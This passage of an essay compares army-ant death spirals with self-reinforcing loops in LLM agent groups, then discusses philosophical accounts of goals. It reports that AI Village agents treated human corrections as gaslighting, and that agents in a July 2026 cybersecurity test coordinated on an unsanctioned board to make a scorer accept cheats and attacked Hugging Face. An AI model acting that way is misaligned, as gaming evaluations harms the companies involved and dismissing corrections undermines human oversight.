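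On another occasion, the agents imagined a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction as gaslighting. Their logs mentioned the document many times, but only because they had been looking for it, just as an army ant's trail is evidence only that ants have walked there. One agent later described the episode in a history of the Village as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

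This search is the Village's closest match to an ant mill. Looking for the document led the agents to write messages about it, and those messages gave them a reason to keep looking.

An error can also remain in an agent's memory after the agents accept a correction. In a game with secret saboteurs, agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An administrator told them the next day that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

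Most of what the agents write has no such influence, because they don't go back to it. They write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and they relearn lessons they have already written down. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where written artifacts made information more stable only if other agents read and reused them. The memory file is different because the software shows it to the agent every session. The agent therefore rereads any error in that file each time, without opening the log that would refute it.

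Better summaries might help, but repeatedly rewriting them can make them worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that as a model keeps updating its notes, they first become more useful, then less so, and can end up worse than no memory at all. Agents also did significantly worse when they stored every experience, according to a study summarized by Harvard D3. They tended to imitate their stored examples, including the mistakes.

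### A store that four agents did not know they shared

The Village agents know about one another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use one another's traces when nobody has told them that other agents exist.

Each run had four agents, two of which held halves of the same problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the other had to add up the digits of 659838. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither could see the other's number. The remaining two agents had ordinary arithmetic problems. The instructions offered each agent a store for intermediate results and described it as part of that agent's workspace, but all four agents shared the same store.

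The agents in this run used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Both found the store empty and saved their own sums, 34 and 39. When they looked again, each saw an entry named for the value it was missing, read it, and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

Abrahamsson and colleagues also ran the same setup with a private store for each agent. Two researchers in the group had built separate versions of the experiment, the second from a written protocol. When the partners shared a store, both submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but they never both did so with private stores.

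One sentence in the instructions had almost as large an effect. When the instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting", at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry in each of the 50 runs. When the researchers removed the sentence, this happened in only 1 run of 50, in both versions. The agents still looked at the store at the start, while it was empty, but they did not look again after their partner had written something.

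An ant senses a scent mark as it walks, but an agent has to open the store, so its habits about when to look matter as much as what the store contains. Once agents saw that someone else's entry was there, they almost always read it. Across both versions of the main study, they did so in 493 of the 501 runs in which one was visible.

Agents did not always believe the entries they read. The two agents with ordinary problems each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their results under the same name, so the second result replaced the first. When the first agent looked up its answer, it found 77, noted that this was wrong and submitted 52, which was right for its own sequence. It could spot the error because it still had the problem to check the answer against. A Village agent reading the note about Heifer International could not check it this way because it had no rejection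 letter to compare it with.

These agents could not have fallen into a lasting loop, because each had at most 20 steps and stopped once it submitted an answer. The experiment shows that agents can find and use a trace by themselves, as they would also have to do in a digital mill.

### Themes that outlasted the text they came from

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) ran their agents for much longer and made the agents' traces fade. Three agents shared a text store and could message one another, but they remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. At the start of each cycle, the software sent every agent an instruction to "Explore and play!" and to continue its work, without specifying the work.

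After each cycle, the software garbled some of the letters and digits in the store and in the agents' inboxes. The chance of garbling, p, depended on the entry's age in cycles, a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − 10)/2))

This gives about 3 percent after three cycles, 50 percent after ten and 95 percent after sixteen, when the software deleted the entry. The entries stayed readable for several cycles and then degraded quickly, whereas a trail with a fixed half-life loses the most scent in its first minute.

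In ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents developed stories, fictional places and filing systems. Some names appeared in almost every cycle for nearly the whole run. Each entry in the store lasts sixteen cycles, so agents have to write a name again at least six times to keep it there for 100. In all ten runs, Jones and Hauert also found themes recurring more than fifteen cycles apart, beyond the level they found after shuffling the same text.

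Some of this persistence could come from words the model tends to use anyway, rather than from the store. Jones and Hauert therefore looked separately at terms that appeared in only one run. Those that lasted included "Aetheria" and "Ghost-Orchard", unusual names that agents with no memory of them would be unlikely to keep producing by chance.

The agents kept the themes going by reading them and writing them again, as ants renew a trail by walking on it. But unlike ants in a ring, which cover the same ground every lap, the agents kept changing their stories. Invented words rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles, and each run had its own characters and setting.

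Jones and Hauert argue that decay forced the agents to keep rewriting, but they had no comparison group with permanent text. With a permanent store, the agents might have rewritten their stories just as often, or let old text pile up unread. Even with decay, much of the text went unread. By the end, the stores held roughly 100 to 150 entries on average, and the agents opened only about eight per cycle.

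### Marks that fade and marks that stay

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, compared the two. Small language models scheduled meetings on a shared timetable of 20 two-hour blocks. Each block had a score for its problems, such as double bookings, and agents proposed changes to blocks with high scores. When a change helped, the software marked the block as being in good shape. The mark lost half its strength every five seconds.

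Rodriguez argues that if the marks never fade, blocks that agents improve early keep looking finished even when they still need work. The agents solved 29 of 30 easy problems with fading marks and 26 with permanent marks. A difference that large would come up fairly often by chance (p = 0.35).

Rodriguez's other results make the difference look even less reliable. When he turned off fading and two other features together, the agents solved 27 problems, one more than with only fading turned off. In his main experiment, the complete system, with fading on, solved 78 of 90 easy problems, or 86.7 percent, the same rate he reports for permanent marks. If fading does add ten percentage points at this level of difficulty, detecting it dependably would take well over 100 problems per group.

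The clearest stuck loop in this experiment involved a single agent, in a version run for comparison with the groups. The agent always worked on the block with the most problems. If its change failed, that block still had the most problems, so the agent tried it again. In 180 of 270 runs, it made no successful change in any of the 50 rounds. The agent's rule kept sending it back to the same block, but nothing reinforced that choice over time, so this was not lock-in through positive feedback. A rule to skip a block after several failures might have let it move on.

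*PhGPO* (2026) also compares marks that fade with marks that don't, but in a single model learning from its own record rather than a group of agents following one another. Its method builds up "pheromone" values for moving from one software tool to another and uses them to guide the model's later attempts. With evaporation, the trained model completed about 20.3 percent of test tasks. Without it, the model completed 16.3 percent, slightly fewer than the 16.7 percent it completed with no pheromone at all. Freezing the values gave 18.7 percent, so in this test it was better to stop adding marks than to keep adding them and never remove any.

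In theory, scent that fades slowly can lock a group into an old choice even when a better one is available. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) models engineered worms that choose among food patches one after another. A patch's chance of attracting the next worm is proportional to its scent multiplied by its attractiveness. Suppose each visit adds one unit of scent, and a new patch is twice as attractive as the old one but has only one fresh mark. If a tenth of the scent fades between visits, a constantly visited old patch levels off at 10 units, and the next worm has a 17 percent chance of choosing the new patch. If only a hundredth fades, the old patch levels off at 100 units and the chance is 2 percent.

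None of these experiments shows lock-in among language-model agents. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not vary fading, Jones and Hauert did not include a permanent store, and the difference Rodriguez found could be due to chance.

To test this directly, an experimenter could let a group of agents settle on one method for a task and record it in a shared store, then make a second method better. If agents with permanent shared notes kept the old method much longer than agents with fading shared notes, and agents with private notes switched sooner than either, the shared notes would be the likely cause of the delay. The experimenter would have to tell every group when to check the store, because one sentence about checking changed the result from 50 runs to 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

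### Errors that readers keep renewing

Even if fading helps, it can remove only marks that agents stop renewing. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes a case where fading should work well. On a blockchain, a shared public record, programs can find tasks by looking for entries marked as open. Changing an entry costs a fee. If a task becomes outdated and nobody pays to close it, programs can keep wasting effort on it indefinitely. An expiry date would solve this, and a reward that shrinks over time might too.

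An error that agents keep repeating is harder to remove. *What Happens When Digital Pheromones Don't Evaporate*, by the AI agents newagent2 and pubby, describes a network of 19 agents that publish permanent records and cite one another's. One agent claimed to have 145 lessons when it had 86. Another record corrected the figure, but agents cited the false claim more often. When the software condensed an agent's working memory, it tended to keep whatever the agent had cited recently, so the error was more likely to survive. The account is an anecdote from the project itself, with no systematic count of such errors.

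The two agents attribute this to traces that do not evaporate, but the trail equation suggests that evaporation alone would not have fixed it. If agents repeat the error five times as often as the correction, the error's trace ends up five times as strong, however fast traces fade. Faster fading weakens both, and the correction would become too faint to notice before the error did.

A ring of ants has the same advantage over a stray's trail, because it has more ants to renew it.

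As a remedy, the network's agents took turns checking one another's recent claims against the original records. These checks should catch the figure of 145 no matter how often other agents repeat it. When newagent2 and pubby wrote their account, the checks had been running for only a week, and nobody had tested fading.

### Moltbook

The traces in the Village and the citation network changed what agents did next. The millions of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, seem to have had little effect of this kind. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If those figures are complete, over a million agents had never posted. Science News reports about 200,000 verified agents.

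*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined how the site changed over time. The number of daily posts rose quickly to tens of thousands and stayed high. The average content of a day's posts soon barely changed from day to day, though individual posts remained very different. New phrases kept appearing and old ones kept dropping out, with no sign that the agents were settling on a common vocabulary.

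Li and colleagues found that votes and comments had a negligible influence on an agent's later posts, no clearer than in shuffled data. If upvotes worked like ants' scent trails, agents should have written more posts like the ones that did well. The agents also did not become more like those they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that an agent's behavior on Moltbook depends mainly on a configuration file describing its character, and much less on how others respond. People also sent the agents there, often with instructions about what to say, and some people say they wrote the most alarming posts themselves. A Moltbook agent is thus more like an ant walking its own route through a crowd than one following a trail.

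These findings cover only what the agents wrote about, so a reply might still prompt an agent to post again sooner. An experimenter could test this by hiding all votes and replies from a random group of agents. If those agents kept posting as often as the others, and about the same things, feedback from the site would not be needed to sustain either the rate or the topics of their posts.

Some agents are allowed to edit their own configuration files, and researchers have documented cases of their personalities drifting. Such edits could make a passing influence last, because an agent that rewrote its file in response to a post would start every later session from the new version, as a Village agent starts from its memory.

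### The July 2026 message board

Agents on another board did act on what they read. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reported about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 messages per agent.

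The agents were apparently trying to understand how the program that scored their test worked. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes efforts over several days to make the scorer accept cheats.

Over the seven days that the investigation covered, the board averaged about seven messages a minute, more than five times the rate at which HurumoAI's agents planned their outing. Volume alone does not show which loop was worse. The outing messages led only to more messages, while agents on the board were trying to learn about the scorer, which existed outside their conversation, and their ideas about it could turn out to be right or wrong. The scorer had a role similar to that of prey in an army ant raid, and a mill has nothing equivalent.

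A group with a purpose can still get stuck on a wrong idea. If the first popular theory about the scorer had been wrong, hundreds of agents could have spent days building on it, as the Village agents built on Heifer's supposed endorsement. Unlike ants in a mill, they would have a reason to drop the theory when an attempt failed, provided they posted the failure and others read it.

The coordination had a purpose, but it served only the agents' own goal, at the expense of the company running the test and the company they attacked.

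The agents' purpose was reconstructed from their records, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A more direct test would be to compare the agents' posts before and after a change to the scorer. Agents that were studying the scorer should change what they post, while agents that were only responding to one another would have no reason to.

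## Whether a circling column has a goal

Beebe wrote that the ants in his column "fully believed that they were on their way to a new home" (quoted in Futility Closet). In his account, the ants' goal was to reach a new home, not to walk in a circle. Writers who call a mill pointless may mean that no ant is trying to walk in a circle, that the circling benefits no one, or that the group itself has no goal.

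Presumably no ant aims to form the ring, since a nearly blind ant could hardly have had any notion of Beebe's whole circuit. Ants in a successful raid also have no leader and do not aim at the overall pattern, so the lack of an aim in individual ants does not distinguish a mill from the patterns that feed the colony.

The ring seems to do nothing for the ants or their colony, although flatworms may gain from their own mills. It could still benefit another animal, such as a lizard that ate the exhausted ants, but nobody would say that the ants circle in order to feed lizards. So a benefit alone does not give the ring a goal, and anyone who thinks the lack of a benefit rules out a goal needs an argument for that.

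The claim about the group is the hardest to judge, because philosophers and scientists disagree about what a goal is.

### Returning to a course

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes two signs that the philosopher Ernest Nagel used to recognize goal-directed behavior. Behavior is plastic if the system can reach the same state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to events that could otherwise keep it from that state. Bedau's example is the water in a mammal's blood. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, so the blood stays about 90 percent water.

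The biologist Daniel McShea uses the same two signs in what he calls field theory. He adds that a larger structure, the field, surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it. For example, a homing torpedo moves within the sound of its target ship, and that sound can steer it back whenever it strays. According to *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), this kind of goal-directedness requires no intention, so it does not matter that the ants have no notion of the ring.

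If the goal state of Beebe's column was traffic around the loop, the column showed persistence when it re-formed after an hour of rain. This still counts even though the column later broke up, because Nagel required a system to cope with disturbances only within limits. Fabre's caterpillars showed persistence more clearly, since they left the rim of the pot several times and came back.

There is much less evidence of plasticity, which would require groups of ants to end up circling from many different starting points. Most raids and migrations never end in a ring.

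*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) defines a measure for each sign and tests both on bacteria following a chemical and a person following heat. Persistence is how much more often than chance an individual moves toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity depends on how much longer the individual's path is than the direct route a perfectly goal-directed individual would take from the same distance.

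An experimenter could lift ants off a ring, put them down five centimeters away and record their next steps. If 80 of every 100 steps took them closer to the ring, compared with about 50 by chance, the ants would be persistent with respect to the ring. But ants lifted off a straight trail might do just as well. The experiment would show that ants return to a line of scent, but not that it matters to them whether the line forms a loop. Lee and McShea also warn that their scores cannot settle whether a system should be called goal-directed.

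Bedau objects that a defective system can be persistent and plastic with respect to the wrong state, and anyone who identifies goals by persistence and plasticity would have to call that state its goal. The objection applies even more directly to a mill. If a mill is trail following gone wrong, circling would count as the ants' goal for as long as the malfunction lasted.

### The marble in the bowl

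A marble in a bowl passes the same tests, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns when something pushes it away. Nagel admitted that the concept of a goal would be superfluous if every process that restores an equilibrium had one.

According to the trail equation, the scent on a ring also settles back to one level as long as traffic is steady, but nobody would call that level a goal.

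Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables be independent, so that the value of one doesn't restrict the values of the others. Bedau replies with a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and length vary independently, but the pendulum has no goal. It still has none when a magnet under its steel bob gives it two independent forces that restore it to rest.

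In a later version, Nagel required that the balance come from the way the system is built, and not from laws of nature alone. A governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady, but once it is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed with the governor's arms in any position. Bedau answers that a bowl can be smashed too, and then the marble no longer returns to the bottom.

As Lee and McShea describe Nagel's view, the marble lacks a set of parts that respond to one another, so that some correct for changes in others. A mill has many such parts, but they mostly fail to correct for one important change, the loss of traffic when ants drop out.

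Ants may correct for damage to the path itself, though. Science News Explores' *Pothole repair, insect-style* describes researchers who drilled holes in strips of wood and placed them in an army ant colony's main trail. The first ant to reach a hole stretched across it and rocked back and forth. If ants did this in a mill, a follower of Nagel would have a stronger reason to call the ring goal-directed, even though the path leads nowhere.

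In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree, and so is a hurricane, which restores itself over a warm ocean. The degree depends on how many nested levels of structure a system has and how many kinds of parts. The ball has one level, while a dung beetle that steers by the Milky Way has many.

On this view, the individual ants in a mill are goal-directed because the scent around them guides them back when they stray, even though they made the scent themselves. McShea and Babcock treat an embryo the same way, since its cells secrete the substances that guide them.

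It is less clear whether the ring as a whole has a goal. In field theory, a field has to be larger than whatever it guides, and the scent trail is large compared with an ant but not compared with the ring. A defender of the theory might say that the field is something around the whole ring, such as the wall of a dish or the shape of a river bank. Even then, the ring would have a goal only in the sense that a marble does, so it could still be called pointless.

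An earlier paper, *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023), argues that talk of goals makes sense only where failure is possible. For example, squirrels eat most acorns, and a lion usually misses the gazelle. Beebe's column could fail too, but what counts as failure depends on which goal we assume. If the ants were heading for a new home, they failed by circling, and the breakup of the ring gave them another chance to get there. The breakup would instead be the failure if the goal was to keep the ring going.

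Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's behavior or wiring will exclude the marble from having a goal. He argues that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anything. If an animal used a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's motion would contribute to a goal, although it would roll exactly as before. The beneficiary must also have interests of its own. A vortex in a draining bathtub needs water to keep going, but the water is not good for the vortex, because the vortex has no interests.

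A ring of ants needs traffic to persist, as a vortex needs water. On Bedau's account, the ring has no goal because nothing with interests seems to benefit from it in the right way. Anyone who accepts this argument infers the lack of a goal from the lack of a benefit, so they cannot count the two as separate evidence that a mill is pointless.

The account also has to allow for failure, since a woodpecker can hunt for grubs in a tree that has none. Bedau says that his imaginary organ gives the animal a good sense of balance "under normal conditions". For ants, that raises the question of which conditions are normal for trail following.

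### What trail following is for

One answer comes from natural selection. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. In a 1984 book, Ruth Millikan defined a trait's function as what its earlier copies did that helped to get it copied again. A trait can therefore have a function that it rarely performs, as sperm cells have the function of fertilizing eggs even though hardly any of them do.

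Trail following presumably spread because it kept workers with their colony and brought them to prey together. Ants in a mill may follow as well as they do on any raid, but following no longer serves either purpose. This can happen without any defect in the ants, just as a working compass points the wrong way next to a magnet.

On this account, the ring has no function if it is a by-product of trail following. That conclusion depends on the behavior's history, so seeing a ring survive repeated disturbances would not change it. Changing it would require evidence that milling had helped colonies, perhaps by keeping lost workers in one place until the colony's column came past. None of the field reports describes a colony recovering its workers this way.

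Wright's formula might seem to give the ring's scent a function. The scent keeps ants on the ring, where they renew it, and this effect helps explain why the scent persists. An account that requires selection among ants or colonies gives the scent no function, because the scent built up lap by lap without giving any colony an advantage over another.

### What an aim would predict

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior (as summarized in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). For a mill, the question is whether assuming that the ring is trying to keep itself going helps people predict anything that a rule for individual ants does not.

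As long as nothing disturbs the ring, ants trying to preserve it would behave the same as ants following a rule like the one in Couzin and Franks's model, which is to follow the trail and dodge other ants. The difference should show when the ants meet another trail that leads away. A group trying to preserve its ring should ignore that trail or come back from it, while ants that follow whatever is in front of them should sometimes take it. Beebe's ants followed a stray out of the ring and, as far as he could see, did not return. The rule allows for this, but explaining it by the supposed aim requires an extra assumption, such as exhaustion.

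Beebe's own idea, that the ants were moving to a new nest, explains why most of them carried eggs or larvae and suggests that they would have put their loads down at a suitable site. The rule predicts neither. One could add a second rule for picking up larvae and a third for where to stop, but the single aim of moving is a shorter explanation.

On Dennett's view, it is reasonable to say that what was left of the colony in Beebe's column had a goal while it circled, although circling was not the goal. The case is weaker for Schneirla's ring, because his ants were apparently a few hundred lost foragers and the rule is enough to explain everything reported about them.

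### Putting a number on it

MacDermott and colleagues, who work on AI, turned Dennett's idea into a score. They compare two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random, and the other assumes that it has a particular goal but may pursue it imperfectly. In a single choice, the second prediction gives an option with value u a probability proportional to

e^(βu)

where β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. If β is 0 the choice is random, and if β is very large the system almost always picks the best option. The researchers use whichever β fits the observed behavior best. The score is then the average of

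ln(p / r)

where p is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to what the system actually did, and r is the probability of doing it at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, p is 1 and r is ½, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the score is 0.19. If it does so half the time, the score is 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

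The result depends heavily on which goals are on the list of candidates. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly that, so an ant that never leaves the mill gets a perfect score if the list includes "walk this circuit in this direction." The score can also be misleadingly low if the list omits the goal the ant is actually pursuing.

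A system also scores 0 for anything it cannot affect. An ant in a ring with no way out cannot affect whether it reaches food, so it scores 0 toward food even if it would leave for food at the first opportunity. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence does not show that a system has no goal.

Reaching a goal is also weak evidence of aiming for it when the goal is easy to reach. In one experiment with simulated agents on a small grid, enlarging the target region lowered the agents' score for goal-directedness toward it, because more ways of moving would have reached it. Ants in a narrow circular trough can hardly avoid circling, so their circling is weak evidence that they aim to circle. This reason for doubt doesn't apply to Beebe's ants, which had the whole forest floor around them.

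Successful raids would not show whether army ants are directed toward the prey or the trail, either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an end only through some means, the system scores at least as high on goal-directedness for the means as for the end. So if the ants can reach prey only by staying on the trail, they will look at least as directed toward the trail as toward the prey. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to separate the trail from the prey usually found at its end, then let the ants choose between them.

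### Blocking the ring and opening a way out

There seems to be no published experiment in which anyone blocked a mill or gave it an exit. Ordinary trails have been blocked, however. In *Variation in Reflective Flow Explains Speed of Obstruction Circumnavigation on Atta colombica*, Prendergast, Harrison and Baudier obstructed the foraging trails of one leafcutter nest and tested what affects how long the ants take to get around an obstacle. Ants on a foraging trail clearly gain something by getting around it, whereas ants in a mill would only be able to go on circling.

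Suppose an experimenter starts a mill on a sheet of paper and lays a short barrier across part of the ring. The rule that ants follow scent and nestmates predicts that they will spread along the barrier until some find scent or nestmates on the far side, and the ring will close again with a bulge in it. A long barrier might scatter them. In a second trial, the experimenter leaves the ring unblocked and adds a side path to some prey. Under the same rule, few ants should take the path if it is unmarked, and many should take it if its scent is stronger than the ring's.

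If the ring itself is the ants' goal, they should close it again if it is broken and ignore any exit. The evolutionary account predicts that they will respond to whatever normally leads them to food or to the colony. If foragers bumped into prey and kept walking, that would suggest a problem with the ants as well as with the shape of their trail.

The two most likely results would support these conclusions:

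| Account of goals | The ants close the ring around the barrier | The ants leave by a scented path to food |
|---|---|---|
| Return after disturbance | The ring shows some persistence | The ring is a poor candidate for the goal; scent or food fits better |
| Natural selection | Trail following works, but the ring still has no function | Trail following is doing its job again |
| Usefulness for prediction | No decision, since the rule and an aim at circling both predict this | The rule predicts better than an aim at circling |
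| Formal score | Little evidence if the ants had nowhere else to go | A high score toward both scent and food |

Ants that leave the ring along a scented path to food could be following the scent or seeking the food, so the experimenter would have to vary the scent to tell which. The experimenter could let 200 ants reach the fork one at a time, each on fresh paper so that none can follow another's trail. The exit would have the stronger scent for 100 of them, and the ring would for the other 100. If 90 ants in each group take the more strongly scented branch, the ants score 0.37 toward strong scent and 0 toward either the ring or the food.

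If 90 in each group stay on the ring instead, they score 0.37 toward the ring and 0 toward strong scent. They also score 0.37 toward the food, because at this fork staying on the ring is the same act as avoiding the food. The minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest would turn that last score into −0.37. (Ants tested singly have no neighbors to follow, so the experimenter would also need to repeat the test with a full ring.)

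Food may also be the wrong thing to offer. If Beebe was right about his column, ants on the move might walk past prey and stop only where they found their queen or a place to camp. An experimenter could give exits to circling ants carrying larvae and to circling foragers with empty jaws, with some exits leading to prey and others to a bivouac. If the ants with larvae stopped only at the bivouac and the foragers stopped at the prey, it would make sense to say that the two groups had different goals while they circled.
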